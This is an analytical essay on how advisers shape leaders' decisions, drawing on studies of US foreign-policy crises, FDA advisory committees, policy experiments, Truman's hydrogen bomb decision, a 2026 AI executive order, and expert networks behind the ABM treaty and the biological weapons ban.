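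Schub classified 475 passages by hand as either military (about the adversary's forces) or political (about its domestic politics, its will to fight or what would follow a victory). He then trained a program on these passages to classify the rest, and in tests it was right 88 per cent of the time. To measure uncertainty, he counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". He read the documents to judge who had taken the more aggressive position, because that was too subtle for word counts.

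An official's department predicted quite well the type of information they provided. Advice from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, was mainly political in only 21 per cent of cases. In the same crises, advice from the State Department, which conducts diplomacy, was more than twice as likely to be mainly political.

The amount of uncertainty officials expressed also varied by department, but only slightly. About 5.6 per cent of the State Department's words expressed uncertainty, compared with 5.0 per cent elsewhere. Schub's explanation is that it is harder to judge people's loyalties than to count military equipment such as tanks. Before American troops intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, for example, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while Thomas Mann of the State Department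 warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

Advisers' departments did not predict their policy recommendations. Civilian leaders at the Pentagon took the more aggressive position in 30 per cent of the crises and State Department leaders in 25 per cent, with no real difference in the rest. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, while Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved. Three years later, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, while Rogers consented to it.

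With 61 crises, Schub could easily have missed a moderate difference between the departments, and he left military officers out of this comparison. But if a strong version of Allison's maxim were true, there should have been a clear gap, and Schub found none. The lack of a clear gap fits the later finding that advisers' personal dispositions predict what they recommend. Disposition and post overlap somewhat as explanations, because the hawkishness score counts military and diplomatic careers, and people with those careers tend to fill particular posts.

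Schub didn't measure whether presidents used the information, but his book *Wars of ignorance* (2025) argues that leaders consistently silence the advisers who conduct diplomacy, and so become wrongly certain about how a war will go. The Iraq War of 2003 is an obvious example, since the administration sidelined the State Department and then badly misjudged Iraqi politics after the invasion. Six uncertain words in a thousand seem too few to correct a leader's overconfidence. If Schub is right, the main loss from silencing these advisers is probably their political information.

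### Can good advisers make up for an inexperienced leader?

Iraq is also the main evidence for a different theory. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) compares the wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same officials advised George H.W. Bush, who had long experience of foreign policy, and his son George W. Bush, who had little.

Saunders argues that experienced leaders monitor their advisers better. Experience also affects whether leaders can delegate credibly, and therefore how thoroughly officials gather information. It affects whether leaders can seek out varied advice and how strongly they prefer policies that merely look certain. In her account, George W. Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse, and a seasoned team could not replace an experienced president.

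Jost and colleagues tested a version of this with their records and did not find it. Hawkish advisers pushed decisions in a hawkish direction just as much under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. They also found no significant difference based on how far apart the president and the advisers were in hawkishness.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Saunders studies how well leaders manage advice and the risks they run in war, while the statistical test measures only whether hawkish advisers produce more conflictual decisions. An experienced president might follow hawks just as often but make them defend their assumptions first. The records also end in 1988, before both Iraq wars. Neither study is strong enough to settle the matter, since Saunders compares two wars and the statistical test covers eight presidents. The wars are also hard to compare, because the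 2003 war followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and aimed to replace a government, while the 1991 war aimed to expel an army from Kuwait.

### Which advisers prevail

The four researchers also studied who wins when advisers disagree. *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Schub 2023) describes a study of recommendations in a random sample of their meetings. Hawks had more influence than doves. Advisers who put in more effort before the meeting also had more influence, and most of them were not hawks. Experience and social connections made no difference.

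The proposed explanation for the hawks' success is that leaders defer to them, especially conservative leaders who admire the traits they associate with hawks. In a survey experiment by Jost and Kertzer, members of the American public also deferred heavily to advisers with military credentials, even on non-military questions.

The finding about preparation matters to people who hope to advise governments because effort is easier to change than temperament. But advisers may work hardest on proposals that already have a good chance, so preparation may predict success without causing much of it. In 2025, Schub still listed the study as under revision for the *American Political Science Review*. Kertzer (2026) described the result about hawks a little more cautiously in *Advisers in Foreign Policy*, writing that they "appear to enjoy distinctive advantages" in deliberations.

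### Committees on drugs and medical devices

Foreign policy records contain few decisions about technology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines and medical devices, is a closer comparison. It often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a specific question, then makes a public decision. It is free to reject their advice.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 per cent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. It departed from the advice more often when the committee was divided, but media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

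The pattern looks different for medicines alone, where the FDA followed favourable votes more often than unfavourable ones. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied votes from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*. The FDA approved 97 per cent of new drugs after a favourable vote, but refused approval after only 67 per cent of unfavourable votes.

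These agreement rates don't measure the committees' influence. The FDA's scientists review the same evidence and give the committee their analysis before it votes, so the agency would often have reached the same decision without a committee. The agency also chooses which products to send to a committee. If it sends only the hard cases, its staff are more likely to be undecided, and the committees may have more influence than the agreement rates suggest.

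The disagreements are more informative. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The members voted on whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. It had not asked the committee to vote on whether that was a sufficient reason. Three members resigned. The committee had access, expertise and near unanimity, but the agency chose what it voted on.

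### Experiments with policymakers

The best way to find out what decision-makers would have done without advice is to give it to some of them at random and not to others. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Research Affects Policy*, which reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

The first experiment tested whether local leaders wanted research. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after learning them. They valued large studies more than small ones, but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

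In the second experiment, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters, so *M* is 0.10 in Dahl's notation. Because the mayors were chosen at random, it is much harder to argue that they were already planning to follow the advice.

Ten percentage points is a large effect for a short briefing, but the conditions were close to ideal for an adviser. The letters are cheap, a mayor can introduce them without a long political fight, and a town that dislikes the results can stop sending them. The advice also helped mayors collect more tax, which nearly all of them wanted to do.

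Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to a working relationship in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They randomly offered some US congressional offices a programme that put them in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices later introduced bills that made more use of research than the other offices' bills. The programme changed lawmakers' behaviour, but most bills don't become law.

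Other experiments have looked at how officials interpret evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers changed their estimates more after good news about a programme than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2024) found that US officials' valuations of a programme rose much less than its impact did. Showing officials two programmes side by side made them more sensitive to the difference. Advisers can use this finding with very little effort by including a second option for comparison.

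Even good evidence from an organisation's own experiment may go unused. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted a tested version in only 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change to a message they already sent than to adopt a new message. The cities weren't chosen at random for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Brazilian trial. But it is a good reason to look at how an organisation will carry out advice before asking whether its leaders agree.

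### Decisions about transformative technologies

The finding most likely to apply to technology is that advisers' dispositions affect what they tell a leader. Leaders deciding about an unfamiliar technology know even less than presidents usually know about a foreign crisis, so they have more reason to ask for advice. The measure of disposition is harder to apply because it relied on a survey linking people's backgrounds to their opinions on military force. A person's age, party and war record may not predict much about whether they would build a new weapon or restrict an AI system.

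Some of the psychology probably carries over too. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases that make conflict more likely, such as discounting an offer because a rival made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not one member was in charge, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. A government considering a rival's offer to limit a weapon could make this mistake, and adding more people to the committee may not prevent it. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two differ, which weakens the common objection that such experiments can't tell us about leaders.

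Schub's finding that departments don't determine recommendations is less likely to hold outside the crises he studied, in which the president is paying attention and officials have little chance to put their department first. He suggests that departmental interests may matter more when oversight slackens and the rewards to a department are clearer. Many technology decisions are made under those conditions. They concern budgets, contracts and control of a programme over several years, and a department can gain or lose a great deal.

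The FDA's committees need expertise similar to that of technology advisers, but the agency makes the same type of decision repeatedly, under published rules and with its own scientists to check the advice. It can also withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a government that has tested a new weapon can't erase its rivals' knowledge that the weapon works. A leader deciding on a new technology may also have no earlier decision to learn from, so officials have no record of whose advice has been reliable.

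An average effect is also harder to interpret when decisions are rare. If a briefing raises the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, giving it to a thousand mayors should produce about a hundred extra adoptions, which researchers can count. An adviser with the same influence on a single decision about a weapon would have a one in ten chance of changing the outcome, and nobody could tell from the result whether the advice had changed it. Advising could still be well worthwhile, because the stakes are much higher than in a decision about tax letters. But there is little reason to expect the same 10-point effect, because a leader deciding about a weapon usually hears from several organised groups with opposing interests, while the Brazilian mayors heard from one group of researchers whose advice would bring in money.

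## Rival advisers and last-minute access: the hydrogen bomb and the 2026 AI order

When advisers disagree, the outcome may depend on who speaks to the leader last and who is absent from the discussion. In January 1950 President Truman approved work on a hydrogen bomb against the advice of the government's committee of nuclear scientists. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before it was scheduled, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, called him to object. Trump signed almost the same order twelve days later, so Sacks may have had less of an advantage over the scientists in influence than the cancellation suggests.

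### The scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Conant and Fermi were among its nine members.

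The committee met at the end of October. It estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop it. They also recommended making more atomic bombs, including some for use on the battlefield, so their advice still gave Truman a way to respond to the Soviet test.

The members gave their reasons in two annexes. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority annex. They warned that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", argued that the United States should never build it, and hoped American restraint would set an example. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex, in which they condemned the weapon at least as strongly. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought existing methods could detect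 a test by any country that broke the pledge.

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a large effort but could not conclude that the country should hold back. It is unclear how much the other members knew about the letter. His vote would not have changed the recommendation, but it would have made the committee look less united.

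### The campaign for the bomb

Supporters of the bomb had begun lobbying before the committee met. In early October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, urged his colleagues to pursue it. Ernest Lawrence and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, went to Washington and won over members of Congress. Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea during the war, tried to recruit physicists for the project. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, became one of its most persistent advocates.

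Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb, so in November Strauss and McMahon each wrote to Truman directly. Oppenheimer's committee advised the commission rather than the president, so its opinion reached Truman mainly through the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who agreed with it but was about to leave his post. Meanwhile another senator had mentioned the secret project on television, and the newspapers took up the story.

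Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Johnson wanted the bomb. This arrangement could have given Truman the kind of debate that Krishna and Morgan recommend, in which advisers with opposite biases answer each other. But Johnson got on so badly with the other two that all three met together only twice. In January he took a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who favoured developing the bomb, straight to Truman instead of to Lilienthal and Acheson. Truman told an aide that the paper made a lot of sense.

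On 31 January the three men recommended that Truman order the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible. Lilienthal signed the recommendation despite his doubts, but when he began to explain them to Truman, the president cut him short. According to an official who worked for Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb. His advisers said they could, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. No scientist from Oppenheimer's committee attended the meeting, which took seven minutes according to Lilienthal's diary.

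### Could other advice have stopped it?

Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb and later ran the Pentagon's research, defended the committee in *The Advisors* (1976). He argued that the United States could safely have waited, because even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first, the large American lead in atomic bombs would have protected the country while it caught up. York makes a good case that the committee's advice was sound, but it may still have had no chance of being adopted.

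The record of Truman's intentions suggests that the final meeting had very little influence on his decision about the hydrogen bomb. He had warmed to the Joint Chiefs' paper well before it, and a few days afterwards he told Eben Ayers, a press aide, that there had been no decision to make. Leaders often describe their choices as inevitable, but the meeting was short, which fits what he told Ayers, and a longer one would probably have ended the same way.

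In *The H-Bomb Decision* (1961), the political scientist Warner Schilling argued that Truman picked the course that settled the fewest questions, since an order to study feasibility did not yet commit the country to producing the weapon. That made the order easy for Truman to approve and left its opponents with a harder case to make. Lilienthal wanted a broad review of nuclear policy first, which would have required Truman to delay research while the Soviet Union might be proceeding with its own.

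In *Danger and Survival* (1988), McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, regretted that nobody near Truman had seriously explored a real alternative, the sort of agreement Fermi and Rabi proposed. Such an agreement was a better prospect than setting an example because Truman could have offered it while research continued, but he would still have needed Stalin's cooperation. According to the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb was under way before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist on that project, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

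Even a refusal in 1950 might not have lasted. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a far more promising design, and Oppenheimer and most of his committee stopped resisting. The United States tested a device based on it in November 1952. But the design came out of work that Truman had ordered, and might have come later without that order. Different advice could plausibly have achieved at most a delay, perhaps of a year or more. Oppenheimer's accusers used his opposition against him at his security hearing in 1954, and he lost his clearance.

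### A voluntary review of AI models

The 2026 order was a response to Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating the text. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government early access to their most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, would decide which models counted. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the draft.

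Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system. But when Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves drugs, Wiles rebuked him on social media.

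Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to Anthropic more than to regulation. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Some of the disagreement was also about who would run the testing, since the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to.

Sacks, a venture capitalist with financial interests in the AI industry, opposed most federal regulation of it. He had stepped down as AI czar in late March and moved to PCAST, the president's science council, but he still attended briefings on the order. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that Politico described three camps in the White House, with Sacks in the one that favoured lighter regulation. Politico's description came from two anonymous senior officials,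 and much of what is known about these factions also comes from anonymous sources. Wiles's rebuke and Hegseth's hostility to Anthropic, however, were public.

### The calls before the signing

The White House invited technology executives to a ceremony on Thursday 21 May and cancelled it when some were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. These facts are on the record, but accounts of what changed his mind come mostly from anonymous sources.

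Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* gave the most detailed account. A senior White House official said that Sacks had helped review the order that week and that colleagues expected him to support it. On Wednesday night he began to object that the voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included". The official had an obvious reason to blame Sacks for an embarrassing failure.

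The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is weaker. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from them and Sacks had convinced Trump not to sign the order, but Musk and Meta disputed this. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) quotes Musk's reply that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg's conversation came afterwards.

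Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The dispute remains open because Musk and Zuckerberg could have called on Thursday morning after Trump had decided. They may also have tried to influence him through other people. Semafor reported, again from anonymous sources, that Musk and others had appealed to sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council, which Hassett directs, and on the vice president's staff.

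One of Axios's sources thought the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". But Trump had let the plans go ahead until the last day, so something probably changed on Wednesday night or Thursday morning. Sacks's call is the most likely cause. Trump's public explanation resembled Sacks's argument about China, but this is only modest evidence of Sacks's influence, since Trump had long made that argument himself.

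### What changed in the order

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full, so readers can compare it with the official text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
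| Commerce Department's part in consultations | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary and the head of the institute |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | No authority to create it | Same wording |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Office for coordinating repairs to software flaws | Treasury leads | Treasury leads |

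The first two rows contain the only changes of substance, and even the shorter access period is a smaller change than it looks. In both versions, the period runs up to the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although several news reports described the 90 days as a wait before public release. Developers could also offer less than the maximum, or nothing. The change therefore reduced how much access the government could ask for, but it could not require any under either version.

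How much of this reduction was due to Sacks is uncertain. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an anonymous source credited him with the 30-day limit. But technology companies had already been pushing for 14 days and might have won a reduction without him. The same source credited Sacks with keeping the scheme voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. Both features were already in the May draft, so the calls can't have introduced them, although Sacks may have helped to defend them. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that Sacks praised the signed order for forbidding a licensing system, but that clause was also unchanged from the May draft.

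Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, similarly suggested in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war" over the content. That is roughly right, though cutting the access period by two-thirds was a real concession to the companies.

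In Dahl's terms, the calls probably had a large influence on whether Trump signed on 21 May. The executives were on their way, so the chance of a signing must have been high until that morning. The calls had much less influence on whether he would sign such an order at all, and may have had a moderate influence on the length of the access period.

### Why the last word sometimes works

A late conversation is most likely to change a decision when it gives the leader a reason to follow an existing inclination. Lilienthal spoke last in 1950 and failed. He was asking Truman to give up something Truman wanted, in front of colleagues who had already agreed on a recommendation. Sacks asked Trump not to do something Trump disliked and, if the reports are accurate, did so when nobody who had drafted the order could answer him.

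Stopping a decision at the last minute is also easier than redesigning it. A president can cancel a ceremony in one sentence, but changing an order that gives work to several departments means going back to the officials who negotiated it. Those officials still had their text and their reasons for wanting it. According to anonymous sources, Trump discussed the order on Monday 1 June with Sacks, who still had access to him but this time shared that access with White House staff. Trump signed the order the next day.

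In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) blamed the lack of a reliable way to resolve disagreements. Writing a week before the signing, they feared that policy would depend on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The signed order kept nearly everything the agencies had negotiated, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But Frazier and Rozenshtein were right about the process, because weeks of negotiation had not settled whether an adviser who raised no objection at the briefings could reopen the matter alone with the president.

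Truman's process was more formal on paper, but it didn't work very well either. His three advisers hardly met, and Johnson bypassed the other two. The main difference is that Truman's final decision followed a joint recommendation, so no department could easily complain that it had been surprised. A good process should allow late objections, because an adviser may notice a serious flaw on the last day, but it can require the adviser to raise them in front of the people who know the text.

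In that setting, Bessent or the drafters could have pointed Sacks to the clause on licensing. Sacks could fairly have replied that a later president could issue a different order. He had a second answer within two weeks of the signing, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to the removal of its Mythos and Fable models. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime. The order's licensing clause did not prevent this because Lutnick used a different legal power.

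### New gatekeepers

The contest continued after the order, and by June Bessent was in conflict with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinated cybersecurity policy across the government. According to anonymous sources, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that the two were working closely together.

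Much of the policymaking took place in private. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported in August that officials were working out secret safety measures with companies, while lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". By mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible restrictions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Trump's public position had hardly changed. Johnson's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) describes him defending light regulation that same month. Despite their frequent meetings, advisers who wanted more oversight still had to present it as compatible with beating China.

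In October the contest moved to the new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief. The task force was to report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who, like Sacks, was wary of regulation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bessent and Wiles were still privately encouraging some oversight. Another member, Scott Kupor, acknowledged in an interview that people had different views, but said there was "no daylight" between them and the president on the need to win.

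The task force had 120 days to finish its work, and after about a month it lost one of the two people it reported to, chief of staff Susie Wiles. On 6 November Trump announced that Stephen Miller, one of his most trusted advisers, would replace her from the following Monday (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Two days later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI testing centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

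The importance of Wiles's departure depends on how much she had controlled. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who coordinated the many departments working on AI. But in June, Axios had written that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy. She may have taken on more as the year went on, or the two outlets may have relied on sources who saw different parts of her work. Even if The Information is right, her control had limits, because Sacks called Trump one morning during those eight months without the staff's knowledge.

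Cairncross left later in November. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited anonymous sources who called his departure amicable and said he wanted to give the White House time to confirm a successor before Democrats took over the Senate. But Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Miller had reportedly pushed him out for lacking the right credentials. Both accounts may be partly true, but only Matishak's suggests that the new chief of staff was already choosing who would advise the president on technology.

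Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed Cairncross. Until the Senate confirms her, Clayton is acting cyber director as well as intelligence chief and AI czar (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). One official can therefore present the president with the intelligence about AI threats, the proposed AI policy and the plan for defending computer networks. This could reduce the rivalry that divided Bessent and Cairncross, but it also leaves fewer people well placed to tell Trump that Clayton is wrong.

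In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), an anonymous former official suggested that the change could concentrate more authority in the White House, while a senior administration official, also anonymous, replied that the arrangement was temporary. Documents would be better evidence of how officials are making these decisions, but the administration has declined to release key papers on the voluntary testing scheme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The task force's 120 days end around the start of February 2027, and its recommendations will then go to a White House with Miller, not Wiles, as chief of staff.

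## Advice prepared over years: arms control and biological weapons

David Sacks delayed an AI order for twelve days with a phone call. Other advisers have had more lasting effects by starting years before any leader was interested. From about 1960, American scientists and strategists developed proposals on missile defence and biological weapons, taught them to colleagues and took some of them into government. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. Soviet scientists' advice on nuclear testing also had some success in the 1980s. Another possible explanation in each case is that leaders took the advice because it suited them and would have done much the same without it.

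### The case against defending cities

The best-known account of how experts shaped the missile treaty is *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992). The political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that an American epistemic community, or network of like-minded experts, played a key role in creating the idea and practice of nuclear arms control. No leader had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied on the experts' theories and models for their expectations of one.

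Much arms control theory dates from 1960, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a summer study on the subject near Boston and devoted an issue of its journal to it. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin drew on the study for their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Earlier campaigners had mostly wanted disarmament. Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies who kept their weapons could still cooperate to make war less likely and less destructive. The main danger was that one side might gain by striking first. If both sides had missiles that could survive an attack, such as those on submarines, neither would need to fire in a hurry.

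This reasoning led to the odd conclusion that defending cities could be dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if the country that built it strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the defence can stop the remaining 100. It therefore helps an attacker much more than a victim. A rival that understands this has a reason to build more missiles, or to fire them early in a crisis.

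Leo Szilard, who had failed to reach Truman in 1945, thought of much of this first. Adler credits him with foreseeing the nuclear stalemate about a decade before arms control became prominent, and with being among the first to oppose missile defence. Szilard remained outside government and outside RAND, the research institute that employed many nuclear strategists, but Adler judges that he had considerable indirect influence through people who did affect decisions. This is hard to verify, because a good strategist could have worked out the case against missile defence independently. Still, Szilard argued with many of these people for years, so some of them probably did learn it from him.

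### Entering government

John F. Kennedy's election gave the group its first important posts. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, became the president's science adviser, and Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, joined the White House national security staff. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which hired academics as consultants. Halperin later worked at the Pentagon under President Johnson. Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor in the same circle, became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969 and hired Halperin. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, came from the Ford Motor Company but adopted the group's argument against missile defence.

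Even with these allies, the experts lost the first big decision. In January 1967 McNamara brought the current and former presidential science advisers and heads of Pentagon research to see Johnson. Herbert York, who was there, recalled that all of them advised against building a defence against a Soviet attack. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff and much of Congress wanted one, and an election was coming. In a speech that September, McNamara explained how each side's weapons lead the other to build more, and announced a limited system, supposedly for use against China.

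The scientists then took their case to the public. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how cheap decoys could defeat the defence. People in the suburbs of several cities objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, which probably worried Congress at least as much as the physics did. In August 1969 Nixon's revised version of the system narrowly survived when the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop it.

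### How the argument reached Moscow

The Soviet leadership also had to be willing to limit defences. American scientists could reach it through the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, but their Soviet colleagues did not attend as private citizens. Central Committee files cited in *The paradox of state strength* include a letter of January 1960 in which Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash, proposed a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official nuclear test ban talks. The Soviet Academy of Sciences then asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the party's Secretariat considered the matter in February. This supervision made it harder for Soviet scientists to speak freely, but it also gave them a way to report what they heard.

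At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence, and the Soviet participants were mostly unconvinced. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, organised a smaller Soviet-American group to discuss such questions at greater length. In June 1967 McNamara put the argument directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was indignant at the suggestion that a country should not defend its people.

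Soviet negotiators were ready to limit missile defences by the time formal talks began in late 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two small defensive sites, later reduced to one. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, as The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good* records.

Both governments had reasons to sign that did not depend on Schelling's theory. The American system was expensive, worked poorly and had little support in the Senate. The Soviet Union had a weak system around Moscow and feared that American engineers would build a better one. Nixon also wanted an agreement with Moscow before the 1972 election. Adler's best reply is that a country with a poor defence could just as easily decide to build a better one. The experts had given leaders a reason to see a limit on both sides as a gain.

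Kosygin's reaction is useful because it shows what the Soviet leadership thought beforehand. But between 1967 and 1969, Soviet officials both heard more from American scientists and watched the United States start to build missile defences, and either could explain the change in Soviet thinking. Internal Soviet papers from those years could show which explanation is more likely. If officials were already arguing that defences provoke more missiles before they had much to fear from the American system, the scientists' teaching probably mattered. If the argument appears only afterwards, fear is the simpler explanation.

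Matthew Evangelista has come closest to providing this kind of evidence. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews, concluded that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, found the argument powerful. But Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, recall that Evangelista himself described Cold War history as a "crowded stage". With so many actors involved, it is hard to credit any one group with a treaty.

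Adler also found that the American network consisted of several factions that agreed on some points against common rivals. Haas's theory that experts gain influence by agreeing therefore requires less agreement than it first appears to. The factions could disagree about nuclear strategy in general as long as enough of them agreed about missile defence.

### Meselson and the cheap weapon

The campaign against biological weapons came out of the same circle. In the summer of 1963 Doty helped Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, get a consulting job at the new arms control agency. The agency asked Meselson to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He replied that he knew nothing about them and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead.

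Meselson described what followed in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94. An officer at Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological weapons, showed him a building for producing anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought their low cost was an excellent reason not to make them. He reasoned that the United States could afford expensive strategic weapons and most countries couldn't, so it had nothing to gain by introducing a cheap one.

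An official who cared only about American power could accept this argument, but for some time hardly any senior officials heard it. The agency's director suggested that McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, look into the subject. Bundy answered that he was too busy and that the agency should do it. The subject became more urgent when West Germany's defence minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored in his country. Cabinet members had to consider that request, and people began to read Meselson's papers.

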